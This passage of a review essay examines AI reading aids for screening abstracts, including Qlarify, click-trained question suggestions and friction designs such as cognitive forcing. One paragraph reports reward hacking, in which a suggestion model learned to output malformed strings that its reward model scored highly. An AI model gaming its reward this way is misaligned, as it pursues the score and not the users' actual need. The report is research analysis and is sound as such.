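The second step saves readers from clicking on phrases that the paper doesn't explain further, so only phrases with more detail in the paper are underlined. In screening, missing details can be just as important. If an abstract mentions "two groups" and the paper never explains how people were assigned to them, the system may drop the phrase, and a reviewer looking for randomised trials gets no prompt to ask about it.

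The evidence in the last step is the paragraph most similar to the finished answer, and GPT-3.5 Turbo may not have used that paragraph to write the answer. A false answer will therefore usually come with a paragraph on the same subject, so the reader has to compare the two closely to find the mistake.

### What readers clicked

Fok and colleagues tested Qlarify in three studies. They first interviewed nine researchers, who spent 25 minutes browsing abstracts matched to their interests while thinking aloud. They then put the tool online for three weeks during and after a 2023 database conference, and 275 people used it on 50 of the conference's 248 papers. Finally, they asked 12 researchers, mostly doctoral students, to shortlist papers for a seminar on human-computer interaction, using Qlarify and two simpler interfaces for 15 minutes each.

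| | Interviews | Online deployment | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9 | 275 | 12 |
| Papers on offer | Matched to each person | One conference | One conference |
| Setting | Session with a tutorial | Public website | Session with a tutorial |
| Expansions per person | 20.8 | 3.3 | 15.0 |
| Began from an underlined phrase | 77.5% | 80.4% | 72% |
| Used the AI-written question | 40.1% | 11.8% | 38.9%, plus 11.1% edited |
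| Asked about an earlier expansion | 58% | 27.7% | 30.3% |

Readers in all three studies mostly asked about phrases that the system had already underlined. These figures don't exactly measure uptake, because they leave out the underlined phrases that readers saw and ignored. Menu choices do measure it, because the menu offered the AI-written question every time it opened. In the interviews, people chose that question more often than any of the three fixed ones, but in the deployment the fixed questions made up 88.2 per cent of choices, with Expand alone making up 41.6 per cent.

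Fok and colleagues suggest that interviewees chose the AI-written question more often because their abstracts were more relevant to them. Someone who knows a field well may have a specific question in mind, while someone browsing an unfamiliar paper may just want a definition. This is plausible, but the third study gives some evidence against it. Its participants had papers from a single conference, as in the deployment, but chose the AI-written question almost as often as the interviewees did.

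Participants in both the comparison and the interviews had a tutorial and a researcher present. They also had time to learn that the AI-written questions were good, whereas half of the people in the deployment made no more than two expansions. A visitor trying out a website can press "Define" without thinking, but has to read a full-sentence question before deciding whether to use it. Instruction and practice therefore seem to explain the gap better than relevance does. The evidence is weak, because the comparison had only 12 people, its papers were in a field most of them knew, and Fok and colleagues had by then removed the Why button and made the AI-written question editable.

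Interviewees were the only group whose papers matched their own research, which may explain why they asked follow-up questions about earlier expansions twice as often as the other two groups. People seem to pursue a subject further when they care about it, regardless of which button they use.

The deployment is probably the better guide to how casual users behave, while the interviews better show what a trained and motivated user might do. None of the three studies included people who had screened abstracts with the same tool for months, as a review team might. Such a team would be practiced but not necessarily enthusiastic.

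### Good guesses or easy defaults

The high share of questions that began from underlined phrases could mean that the model correctly guessed what readers wanted to know, or that readers asked about whatever the screen made easiest. Comments from several interviewees supported the first explanation. One felt that the tool could "almost read my mind", and another said that the suggested question was usually the one they already had in mind.

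Another interviewee "tended to default to whatever was already underlined" and found it hard to remember that she could select anything else unless she was really curious. Fok and colleagues think this is not necessarily undesirable, but that designers should consider how such features constrain readers. If the underlined phrases are the ones that matter for the decision, defaulting to them saves effort and does no harm. But the system chooses phrases that are unclear and that the paper can clarify, without information about what the reader is trying to decide.

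An underlined phrase is a weaker default than a pre-ticked box because nothing happens until the reader clicks. But it catches the eye and saves the reader from having to choose and select text. One interviewee, a self-described completionist, said "I want to click them all" and worried about missing something by stopping. The underlining gave this person a reason to ask questions whether or not there was anything to find out.

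The click logs don't show whether readers asked about phrases because they were underlined or because the model had picked phrases they would have asked about anyway, since the underlining was already there when people started reading. Researchers could test this by underlining a random half of the phrases the model picked. Both halves would be equally good guesses, so if readers asked about the underlined half far more often, the underlining would be responsible. Researchers could also ask readers for their own questions before the underlining appeared.

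### Did easier asking lead to more questions?

In the comparison study, each participant used Qlarify, a blank question box below the abstract, and a plain list of abstracts and PDFs, in varying order. They asked an average of 15.0 questions with Qlarify and 9.6 with the box, a statistically significant difference. Fok and colleagues think people asked more with Qlarify because its underlined phrases and one-click questions made asking easier. This increase is the opposite of what designers want when they add friction to make people think.

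This may well be true, but the two interfaces differed in other ways. Qlarify linked each answer to evidence and the box did not, so people may have asked more because they could check the answers. Qlarify also let people ask about an earlier answer, whereas the box kept no context between questions. About 30 per cent of the questions in Qlarify were follow-ups. Without them the average falls from 15.0 to about 10.5, close to the 9.6 for the box. This comparison understates Qlarify's advantage, because the 9.6 includes any follow-up questions that people typed into the box. But it suggests that much of the increase came from being able to ask follow-ups, and less from the ease of asking a first question.

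The questions also differed in scope. Clicking "Define" asks about a single term, while one participant used the box to ask for an explanation of the whole paper suitable for a ten-year-old. Three narrow questions may help a reader no more than one broad one. But participants found some of the box's answers "too high-level", which Fok and colleagues attribute to the general questions people asked without guidance.

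The effect on reading the papers themselves was larger:

| Average per person in 15 minutes | Abstracts and PDFs only | With a question box | With Qlarify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts viewed | 6.0 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| PDFs opened | 5.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Seconds in PDFs | 539 | 262 | 201 |

Participants spent 60 per cent of the session in PDFs when they had only the PDFs, and 22 per cent when they had Qlarify. About four-fifths of that drop also occurred with the blank box, which made no suggestions. People spent less time in the papers mainly because answers were available, and the underlined phrases and suggested questions added relatively little to this effect.

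People viewed about six abstracts in every condition, so they did not use the time they saved to get through more papers. They spent longer on each abstract page when they could ask questions there. Fok and colleagues did not measure the quality of the shortlists, so we can't tell whether this was an improvement. They asked participants how satisfied, informed and motivated they felt. Qlarify scored significantly higher than the plain list on these questions, but none of its leads over the question box remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

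The study shows that people asked more questions with Qlarify and liked using it, but it does not show that they chose better papers. The researcher in the information-foraging example might be finding useful papers faster or making the same choices with less evidence. Expert scores for the shortlists would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

### Errors that no interviewee mentioned

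Fok and colleagues also checked 120 randomly chosen answers from the deployment against the papers, 30 for each of the four types of question. They found 105 (87.5 per cent) entirely accurate, though they report this as "over 88%" in their introduction. With a sample of this size, the true rate could reasonably be between about 80 and 92 per cent.

Seven answers contained false details, such as an invented number, a reference to the wrong section or a wrongly expanded acronym. The other eight wrongly described explicit details as missing from the paper, often because the information was in a table that the system had not processed properly. In screening, an invented sample size could get a paper included, and a false report that information is missing could get one excluded.

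None of the nine interviewees mentioned noticing an error. They created about 187 expansions, so at the audited rate of 5.8 per cent they would have seen about 11 with false details. The true number may be different because the audit covered answers about other papers, and someone may also have spotted a mistake without mentioning it. Still, these were researchers reading about their own subjects and thinking aloud, and three of them began with a paper they already knew in order to test the tool. Fok and colleagues found the errors only through "extensive checking" against the papers, which is work that people doing triage are trying to avoid.

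Readers sometimes used the evidence. In the deployment, they opened the supporting paragraph for 14.8 per cent of expansions and went on to the PDF in about 40 per cent of those cases, or roughly one expansion in 17. In the comparison, 10 of the 12 participants followed the evidence into a PDF at least once. They stayed for an average of 32 seconds, compared with 56 seconds when they opened a PDF from its title. Participants used the link to check answers and to look at figures and tables quickly.

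Newer models would probably produce fewer made-up details than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, but they would not automatically fix the missing tables, because a model cannot report a number that the system did not give it.

### Suggested messages compared with key passages

A reading tool can also help by pointing to the relevant part of the source and leaving the question to the reader. Song, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Configurations and Prompt Guidance in Conversational AI for Question Answering*, compared the two kinds of help. They asked 31 online workers to answer customers' questions about iPhones using a reference document of about 3,300 characters. Each person wrote four answers, one in each of these conditions:

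- They had only the document.
- They also had a chat with GPT-4, which had already received the question and the document.
- They had the chat and three buttons with suggested messages, which asked GPT-4 to summarise the document, paraphrase the question or explain how it could help.
- They had the chat, which opened with a list of key sentences that GPT-4 had copied from the document.

GPT-4 also answered each of the seven questions once by itself. A separate group of 106 raters compared pairs of answers without knowing who had written them. Song and colleagues converted the results into Elo ratings, which average 1500 and are higher for answers that won more of their comparisons.

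| Who or what produced the answer | Average of all answers | Average of the best seven |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 1592 | 1592 |
| Person with chat and suggested messages | 1525 | 1645 |
| Person with the document only | 1501 | 1617 |
| Person with chat | 1486 | 1639 |
| Person with chat and key sentences | 1467 | 1623 |

Across all answers, the suggested messages made no clear difference to quality. Answers written with them had the highest average quality of the four conditions with a human writer, but the differences among those four could have been due to chance. GPT-4 alone had the highest average overall, though even its lead over the weakest condition was only marginally significant.

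The ranking changes when only the best seven answers in each condition count. Answers from people with the chat, with or without suggested messages, were then rated significantly higher than those from GPT-4 alone, and the paper's abstract reports that suggested messages helped to improve on the AI's output. But this compares the best 7 of 31 human answers with all seven of GPT-4's. Song and colleagues defend the comparison because it uses equal numbers of answers, but acknowledge that it has limited practical use, since nobody knows in advance which answers will be best.

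Selecting the best answers could produce this result by itself. The standard deviation of the human answers was about 112 points after allowing for differences between the questions. Picking the top 7 of 31 from a normal distribution with that spread would raise the average by roughly 140 points. The increases were between 116 and 156 points, and people with only the document also overtook GPT-4. A fair comparison would have had GPT-4 write 31 answers to match each condition and kept its best seven too.

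Participants who had buttons with suggested messages asked GPT-4 to paraphrase text, and asked how it could help, significantly more often than those with only the chat. They also received more replies that Song and colleagues classed as successful. But about 91 per cent of all GPT-4's replies were successful, so sending more messages would by itself produce more successes. Summarising and paraphrasing are also among the easiest tasks for a language model, which is partly why Song and colleagues chose them for the buttons.

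The experiment gives no strong reason to prefer either suggested messages or key passages over the other. The task was writing, not triage, the three suggestions were the same for every document, and the "highlights" were listed in the chat window instead of marked on the page. The experiment shows that three buttons can change what people ask without a detectable change in the quality of their writing.

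### How companies train suggestions on clicks

GPT-4 wrote Qlarify's questions from a prompt, with no further training. Companies with millions of users can go further and train a model on which suggestions people click. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Clicks to Preference*, describe how ByteDance did this for Cici, its conversational assistant, which shows three suggested questions at a time. Their stated objective is to find the model settings θ that maximise

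E_h E_(s₁, s₂, s₃) [ CTR(s₁, s₂, s₃) ]

Here h is the conversation so far, and s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the suggestions the model generates in response to it. CTR, the click-through rate, is the probability that the user clicks at least one of them. The two E's average over conversations and over the lists of suggestions the model might generate. The formula has no term for what happens after the click, such as whether the answer was correct or the user learned anything.

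Yin and colleagues first prompt a model to write suggestions and collect users' clicks on them. They then fine-tune a model on the clicked suggestions and train a second one, the reward model, to predict which of two suggestions a user would prefer. Finally, they train the fine-tuned model further, using the reward model's scores for its suggestions. In a seven-day test, the resulting model's suggestions attracted 34 per cent more clicks than the prompted model's.

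Yin and colleagues acknowledge that clicks are imperfect evidence. Users tend to click the first suggestion because of its position, which is large-scale evidence for the kind of default that the Qlarify interviewee described. To reduce this bias, the researchers trained the reward model only on cases where the user had skipped the first suggestion for a later one. They add that a click often marks "a sufficient but potentially suboptimal choice", because people pick the best of three suggestions and may have wanted something else.

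A model can also learn to produce text that the reward model scores highly but people don't like, which researchers call reward hacking. When Yin and colleagues removed a penalty for unusual text, their model sometimes produced badly formatted strings that scored well but were useless as questions. The final system therefore combines the click-based reward with others for variety, length, safety and general quality.

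With these additions, training on clicks did not make the suggestions worse in reviewers' judgment. Across 100 test conversations with three suggestions each, reviewers judged 80 more suggestions useful than in the prompted version. Clicks and usefulness tend to overlap because people rarely click on suggestions that make no sense.

In screening, there may be less overlap between the questions readers click and the questions that help them, because the most inviting question often doesn't settle the decision. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30 of every 100 readers click "What did the authors find?" and the answer improves the decision of two of them. Only ten click "Did the trial include children?", but the answer stops eight of them from including an ineligible paper. A system trained on clicks will show the first question, although the second helps four times as many people. A click-based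 objective would not correct this problem if it arose.

Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Over Clicks*, make a similar objection based on a shopping assistant at Alibaba. They note that people may click on a suggestion even if the assistant cannot answer it, it rests on a false claim, or it adds nothing to the conversation. They had a larger language model score each suggestion for answerability, factuality and information gain, then multiplied the three scores so that a suggestion that failed on any one would score low overall. They first trained their own model on clicked examples, then on this combined score instead of predicted clicks. Use of the chat rose by 6.8 per cent compared with a baseline also trained by reinforcement learning, and orders rose by 8.5 per cent.

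A company can therefore aim for quality without losing engagement. A triage tool could use the same method with a different definition of information gain, such as whether the answer would settle one of the review's criteria. It would also need a more careful definition of answerability, because penalising questions that the paper cannot answer would hide what the paper leaves out, as Qlarify's second step does.

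### Whether suggestions narrow what people ask

Training on clicks can also make suggestions more alike. In *CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search*, Min, Huang and colleagues (2025) used predicted clicks to train the model that generates suggestions in Baidu's assistant. On general questions, the predicted click rate rose by 60 per cent, but a score for the variety of each list fell from 85.6 to 65.7. On a creative-writing task, the variety score fell from 81.4 to 59.4.

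The scoring method helps explain why variety fell. Min and colleagues score a list by adding up the predicted click rates of its questions. Suppose that 60 per cent of readers care about a paper's results and 40 per cent about its methods, and that each reader clicks every question on their preferred subject. Three questions about results score 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.8, while two about results and one about methods score 1.6. The first list scores higher even though it offers nothing to 40 per cent of readers. A predictor that had learned that people skip repeated questions would reduce the problem. Min and colleagues' predictor does take the earlier suggestions into account, but variety still fell.

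To restore variety, Min and colleagues added training examples that favoured the more varied of two lists with similar predicted clicks. The variety score on general questions rose back to 86.0, and the gain in clicks grew from 60 to 70 per cent. Increasing variety therefore did not reduce clicks, at least within one list.

Suggestions can also become more alike across users. Wu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Passive and Active*, studied the questions that a ByteDance system offers before a conversation starts. The system learned from clicks on its own suggestions, so it could not detect interests that those suggestions had never covered. The most popular 1 per cent of suggestions received 70 per cent of all exposure. Wu and colleagues therefore also trained the system on questions that users had typed themselves, after adjusting for the difference between casual typing and polished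 suggestions. The number of different questions clicked rose by 56.5 per cent, but the share of users who clicked any suggestion rose by only 0.54 per cent.

The questions that readers type or edit, and the phrases they select when nothing is underlined, are the best evidence of what a reading tool's suggestions have missed. In Qlarify's comparison study, 28 per cent of questions began from text that readers had selected themselves. If the suggestions are so convenient that readers stop writing their own questions and selecting their own text, designers lose the information they need to improve the tool.

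None of these company studies shows that users became less curious. Readers may ask the same questions whether the suggested list is varied or repetitive. The 2025 and 2026 studies of people's own behaviour examined related tasks and had mixed results.

In *Learning by Chatting* (2026), a diary study in which people used either ChatGPT or Google to learn about a subject, 32 of 98 ChatGPT entries described starting with a narrow or specific query, compared with 5 of 140 Google entries. This suggests that people explored less from the outset with ChatGPT, although *Learning by Chatting* cautions against treating the counts as measurements. The narrowing happened at the first query, before any suggestion based on the conversation could have influenced it, so a chat window may encourage specific questions by itself. If so, a blank question box is not a neutral baseline for judging suggestions.

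*Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) measured how far people's ideas differed from one another before and after they worked with an AI. Variety fell slightly when the AI made suggestions, fell further when it led the work, and rose when it asked questions. The analysis was exploratory and concerned ideas, not questions about a document, but it suggests a useful distinction between reading tools that offer a finished question to click and those that ask readers what they need to find out.

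*From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) found that an AI can broaden what people look at by starting the conversation. While exploring a content feed, 14 people had a chat that the AI opened, and another 14 had to open it themselves. The variety of what they saw rose by 1.24 bits in the first group and 0.43 bits in the second. These gains are equivalent to going from four equally common topics to about nine in the first group and about five in the second. Half of the second group had not opened the chat after five minutes, so part of the benefit may have come simply from getting the conversation started. Both groups felt equally in control.

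*What Makes a Question Curious* (2026) analyzed chat logs. After a model asked a question that expressed curiosity, the user's next message tended to be longer and to contain more exploratory questions than after other kinds of question. Results were mixed on whether the user asked any question at all. The study compared similar conversations but did not assign the questions at random, so users who were asked curious questions may already have been more engaged.

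These studies suggest that the effect of suggested questions depends on what designers build them to do. Systems designed to get clicks increasingly suggest popular questions unless something counteracts this, while an AI designed to introduce variety can do so. The evidence on document triage is more limited, but participants in Qlarify's comparison study noticed one kind of narrowing. They had to start every question from a phrase in the abstract, which made it awkward to ask about the paper as a whole. Many wanted the same screen to include both underlined phrases for exploring details and a blank box for asking questions the abstract had not raised.

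## How added effort and interactivity change the use of AI help

Qlarify made it easier to ask about an abstract, and people asked more questions. Some designers instead add friction, which is effort or delay that an interface puts between a person and an action. They make AI help harder to get or accept, hoping that people will think before they rely on it.

### Where the effort falls

An interface can require effort before it shows AI help. A screening tool might hide its summary behind a button, make the reader wait 30 seconds for it, or withhold it until the reader has marked the abstract "include" or "exclude". A button lets readers skip the help altogether. Deciding first gives them a view of their own to compare with the AI's. A delay gives them time to form such a view, but they may not use it to think about the abstract.

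An interface can also require effort before a reader accepts a suggestion, such as confirming it or typing a reason for agreeing. Requiring a reason only from readers who overrule the suggestion makes accepting it easier than overruling it, which will probably increase reliance, while requiring a reason only from readers who agree should reduce it.

Readers can also spend effort exploring the help they get. Interactivity, the extent to which a reader can question, expand or change the text on the screen, lets them do this. The effort is mostly voluntary, and readers may gain something from it, such as a detail that the first answer left out.

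### Cognitive forcing

Much of the interest in added effort comes from medicine. A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick, habitual judgement during a decision. Examples include a checklist, a pause before a diagnosis, or a requirement to rule out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They suspected that people rarely examine each recommendation and its explanation, and instead follow the AI according to their general impression of how good it is.

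Buçinca and colleagues showed online workers photographs of meals. For each meal, the workers had to remove the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI, which was right 75 per cent of the time, recommended what to remove and what to add. Some people had no AI, and others saw its advice and explanation immediately, in some cases with a confidence figure. Three further designs added effort:

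- People had to click a button to see the advice.
- People answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- People waited 30 seconds while a message told them that the AI was processing the image.

The analysis covered 199 people. These are the results for the first half of the task, choosing the ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice with added effort |
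|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The added effort reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points but did not improve results overall. When the AI was wrong, people using it still did much worse than people without it. The effects of the button, the delay and answering first did not differ measurably.

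These figures suggest that the added effort made people more selective about the AI's advice, not just more likely to ignore it. If they had ignored it regardless of whether it was right, they would have had to do so a little under half the time to raise their success on the AI's wrong answers from 8 to 27 per cent. Their overall success would then have fallen to about 50 per cent, but it stayed at 57. They probably rejected a few right answers that they would otherwise have accepted, which would explain why the overall score barely moved.

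Participants found the designs with added effort more complex, rating their complexity 2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64 for the simpler designs. Average trust and liking were only slightly lower, and the differences could be due to chance. But people who did best when the AI was wrong tended to trust and like the system least. Buçinca and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between how well a design works and how acceptable it is. Another possible explanation is that people who catch an AI making mistakes stop trusting it.

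Buçinca and colleagues then divided participants by need for cognition, or how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, people high in this trait gave a fully correct answer 2 per cent of the time with the simple designs and 11 per cent with the designs that required more effort. For people low in it, the rate rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which could have been due to chance. The researchers warn that forcing people to think may widen the gap between the two groups. The evidence for this is thin, because on the easier task of choosing what to remove, the two groups gained almost equally (from 8 to 29 per cent and from 9 to 26 per cent).

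Surprisingly, people who enjoy thinking gave the effortful designs lower ratings for liking and trust, while the ratings of people who don't enjoy it hardly changed. Any disadvantage for the second group came from benefiting less from these designs rather than from finding them more annoying.

People could still stop using such a tool if it annoys them. Riva, an expert quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, expects professionals in medicine or law to tolerate friction more than consumers, who "typically abandon systems that impose cognitive demands". Systematic reviewers are closer to these professionals, but they may become less tolerant after screening many abstracts in an afternoon.

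Designers can also make people think by leaving out part of an explanation. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

### Friction for some questions only

A tool could spare people much of the effort of friction by adding it only where they are likely to do better without help. Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, tested this with 100 online participants and 60 multiple-choice questions on US foreign policy, mathematics, computer science and biology. Participants answered the first 20 questions, five per topic, without AI. On the other 40, they could press a button to see the answer predicted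 by a version of GPT-3.5.

For 53 of the participants, the button led to a second one on any topic where their quiz score was higher than the model's usual accuracy. (The formula printed in the paper mistakenly reverses this comparison.) A message beside the second button gave both scores (for example, that the AI averaged three out of ten on mathematics and the participant an estimated four) and asked whether they still wanted to see the prediction. Collins and colleagues had lowered the model's accuracy on two topics to vary how often the message appeared.

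| Topic | AI accuracy | People who met the friction | Accuracy without friction | Accuracy in the friction group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign policy | 30% | 42 of 53 | 40% | 46% |
| Mathematics | 30% | 49 of 53 | 67% | 66% |
| Computer science | 60% | 12 of 53 | 55% | 58% |
| Biology | 90% | 0 of 53 | 67% | 67% |

People in the friction group looked at the AI's answer significantly less often on every topic, and their accuracy did not change significantly. The drop in biology, where nobody saw a second button, surprised the researchers, who call it a spillover effect. Participants may have assumed that an AI bad at mathematics was also bad at biology, or the messages may have made them more confident in general. In biology, the friction group did estimate a lower score for the AI than the others did (55 per cent compared with 60) and a higher one for themselves (48 compared with 40).

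The AI was most worth consulting on biology. Looking at it less often did no measurable harm, but both groups scored 67 per cent, when copying the AI throughout would have given them about 90. Similarly, a screening tool that adds friction to its recommendations could make reviewers less willing to use its search function, even if that function is excellent.

It is hard to say how much of the effect came from effort. One extra click is very little work, and the message also included scores that would discourage a sensible person from clicking. One participant called the scores "a major factor". Testing a second button without them would have shown how much the click contributed.

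The scores were also unreliable. The system rated anyone with at least two right answers out of five above an AI with 30 per cent accuracy, and a person guessing among four options would get at least two right 37 per cent of the time. Some participants therefore read that they were better than the AI when they had only been lucky.

Collins and colleagues describe the result as a reduction in overreliance, but a lower click rate means only that people used the predictions less. They did not ask participants for an answer before the prediction appeared, so they could not tell whether a click led someone into a mistake, corrected one or satisfied their curiosity.

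### A warning that doctors did not notice

In *Unseen but Influential* (2026), Hallaert, Albrecq and colleagues tested friction with ten general practitioners. Each doctor worked through two written cases in a mock patient-record system, which displayed diagnostic suggestions that GPT-4 had written in advance. In one case, a pop-up reminded the doctor of their responsibility before the diagnosis appeared, and the system then prompted them to say whether they agreed with it. In the other, the diagnosis appeared immediately. The doctors could edit the diagnosis in both cases.

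Seven doctors edited the diagnosis in the version with the pop-up and three in the version without it. Those three also edited it with the pop-up, so the difference is four doctors. Hallaert and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant (p = 0.0455), but they used an approximation that is unsuitable for so few cases. The exact test gives p = 0.125. Pupil widening, a rough indicator of mental effort, was greater with the pop-up, but this difference could also be due to chance.

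No doctor reported noticing a difference between the two versions. If the effect is real, people may react to a prompt without being aware of it, and interviews would be a poor way to test whether friction works. But the question about agreement may have prompted the edits more than the warning did, since it gave doctors a clear opportunity to object.

The experiment also did not compare correct and incorrect suggestions, so more editing was not necessarily better. A doctor who rewrites a correct diagnosis has relied on the AI too little. Some participants kept diagnoses they disagreed with, which is a more worrying sign, and two reasoned backwards to reconcile the AI's diagnosis with their own.

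### Three ways to modify a language model's advice

*To Trust or to Think* used a simulated AI with short, fixed explanations. *To rely or not to rely?*, by Bo, Wan and Anderson, used written advice from GPT-4o and compared three ways of modifying it. The first added a disclaimer asking people to verify the information. The second coloured the words to which the model had given a low probability. The third left the answer implicit, so people had to work it out from the argument or do the last step of a calculation.

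Each participant in the study answered two logic questions from the US law-school admission test and two questions that involved estimating the contents of a jar in an image. Each participant saw one version of the advice, either modified or unmodified. Bo and colleagues chose the advice so that about half of it was wrong.

The table covers only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. For the jars, any movement towards the AI's number counts as accepting the advice, and advice counts as right if it was closer to the truth than the person's own estimate. The last row for each task is d′, which measures how well people told right advice from wrong and is calculated here from the published rates.

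| | Unmodified | Disclaimer | Uncertain words coloured | Answer implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic: accepted wrong advice | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
| Logic: rejected right advice | 34% | 29% | 48% | 42% |
| Logic: d′ | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Jars: accepted wrong advice | 85% | 78% | 77% | 57% |
| Jars: rejected right advice | 9% | 9% | 7% | 33% |
| Jars: d′ | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The implicit answer had the clearest effect in the jar task. It reduced overreliance by 28 percentage points and increased underreliance by 24, both statistically significant. d′ stayed about the same, meaning that people became less willing to use the advice but no better at judging it. Bo and colleagues think many people did not consider the final calculation worth the effort.

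On the logic questions, the coloured words and the implicit answer both significantly reduced overreliance. Underreliance appeared to rise, but not by enough to rule out chance. The colouring also lowered people's ratings of the advice's accuracy and usefulness. It may have confused them, because uncertainty about the next word does not always mean uncertainty about the claim.

The disclaimer was the only modification that improved appropriate reliance by the study's own measure, and only on the logic questions. This is odd, because its wording never changed and didn't indicate which advice was wrong. Perhaps it reminded people to do checks they could do but would have skipped. The result was only just significant, though, in a study that made many comparisons. Participants also saw the disclaimer only four times, whereas a reviewer might see it thousands of times and stop reading it, as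 Bo and colleagues acknowledge.

More time did not reliably lead to better decisions. In the jar task, the implicit answer nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice, relative to the time they had spent on their first estimate. People also did not seem to know when they had gone wrong, since their confidence on the logic questions rose more after wrong decisions about whether to rely on the AI than after right ones.

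Answering first also did not prevent overreliance. Everyone in this experiment answered first, but on the logic questions, people who saw unmodified advice still adopted more than half of the wrong answers that contradicted their own. The questions were very hard, which probably made people more willing to give up their first answers.

### Questioning documents or reading them

Interactivity lets readers choose whether to put their effort into thinking of questions for a chatbot or into navigating and reading a set of documents. Cipriano, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Q&A or Document-Based?*, a study of 16 blind and low-vision people who use screen readers, software that reads the screen aloud.

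The researchers invented two worlds and wrote 25 linked documents about each, so that no participant could know anything about them beforehand. Participants explored one world through web pages with an index and links, and the other through a chatbot running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that could draw on all 25 documents. Afterwards, without access to either system, they described the world, and a researcher drew a map of the topics and connections they mentioned.

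| Average per person | Linked documents | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Different documents visited | 11.4 | 9.3 |
| Topics in the map | 9.4 | 5.6 |
| Connections in the map | 20.7 | 14.9 |
| Errors in the map | 3.3 | 6.0 |

The error rate was 12 per cent after reading documents and 26 per cent after using the chatbot. The researchers noticed no false answers from the chatbot, so participants seem to have introduced the errors themselves when remembering or connecting what they had heard. An accurate system can therefore leave people with a less accurate understanding of the material than reading does. Participants also had to apply their knowledge to a problem in each world, such as whether to modernise its kinship laws. Six could not give a coherent answer in at least one session, and most of those who failed in only one had used the chatbot in it.

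Ten of the 16 participants thought they had learned more from the chatbot, but by the researchers' measure 11 had learned more from the documents. Participants were almost evenly split on which they preferred. Several liked being able to ask for exactly what they wanted, while one struggled to think of questions without knowing what information the chatbot had. An index avoids that problem by showing readers which topics are covered.

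The chatbot and document versions differed in more than asking versus reading, because the document version included raised maps and diagrams that people could explore by touch, while the chatbot described the same images in words. The count of documents visited also depends on the rule that a chatbot answer counted as a visit only if it covered at least five consecutive sentences from a document. The differences in topics and errors are probably too large for these details to explain fully, but the sample is small, and sighted readers, who can skim, may behave differently.

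How useful a chatbot is for triage depends on the task. Cipriano and colleagues found that the chatbot was better suited to finding particular facts across several documents, which is much of what a reviewer does when screening against fixed criteria. Someone getting to know a field doesn't have criteria yet and may get more from a list of what there is to read.

### Answers with adjustable complexity

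Readers can also change an answer without asking another question. Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, built a chat interface with a slider beside each answer. GPT-5 mini writes five versions of the answer for readers ranging from a college student to a senior researcher. Moving the slider switches between versions and highlights the sentences that have changed substantially.

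Sixteen people, mostly from scientific and technical backgrounds, used this interface and an ordinary chat for 15 minutes each to explore unfamiliar topics. Thirteen valued the slider's flexibility. In the ordinary chat, seven resorted to typing the level of complexity they wanted. But ten wanted clearer differences between the slider's five levels, and some could hardly tell neighbouring levels apart.

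Panigrahi and August then tested five model configurations on 98 scientific questions. An answer passed the jargon test if the share of unfamiliar words rose at each of the four steps from the simplest version to the most complex. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed on 46 per cent of the questions, far more than the 6 per cent expected by chance if each step were equally likely to go up or down. Even so, moving the slider up would often make the language plainer. All the models were much better at making answers longer. Newer models may well do better.

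The study did not measure learning or reliance. A slider has an advantage over a fixed summary because a confused reader can easily switch to a simpler version. But simpler versions contain less information, as most participants preferred, and this is a risk in screening. A reader who leaves the slider at the lowest level to save time may never see that a trial excluded children, since nothing on the screen will show that the detail is missing.

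### Questions put to the reader

The friction described so far makes people wait, click or calculate. A question about the text also adds work, but that work is reading. Teachers have long used adjunct questions to draw students' attention to particular parts of a text. Zhu, Câmara and colleagues (2024) added them to a search engine in *On the Effects of Automatically Generated Adjunct Questions for Search as Learning*.

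The 144 participants spent about 20 minutes learning about a topic from Wikipedia extracts. In three of the four groups, a generated question appeared under each document, and participants had to type an answer, right or wrong, before they could leave the document. The questions asked for a random fact, for a key term of the topic if the document contained one, or for a synthesis of the text. Models older and much smaller than GPT-4 wrote the questions. The learning score is how much participants improved on ten vocabulary terms, as a share of the improvement possible.

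| Average per person | No questions | Random fact | Key term | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents opened | 13.4 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 7.5 |
| Seconds per document | 74 | 128 | 129 | 183 |
| Learning score | 23% | 13% | 23% | 14% |
| Learning score a week later | 17% | 10% | 16% | 11% |

The questions made people read each document for longer, so they read fewer of them. None of the groups with questions learned more than the group without, and those who had to find random facts learned significantly less. The key-term group learned about as much as the group without questions while opening a third fewer documents. This may not mean they learned more efficiently, because their questions were often about the terms in the test, which should have helped them score higher.

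Zhu and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to the time limit, and triage is always time-limited too. Participants took about 10 seconds to write an answer about a random fact and 37 seconds to write a synthesis. At that rate, the researcher with 200 abstracts and four hours would spend 33 minutes answering a random-fact question on every abstract, or two hours answering a synthesis question, not counting the extra reading.

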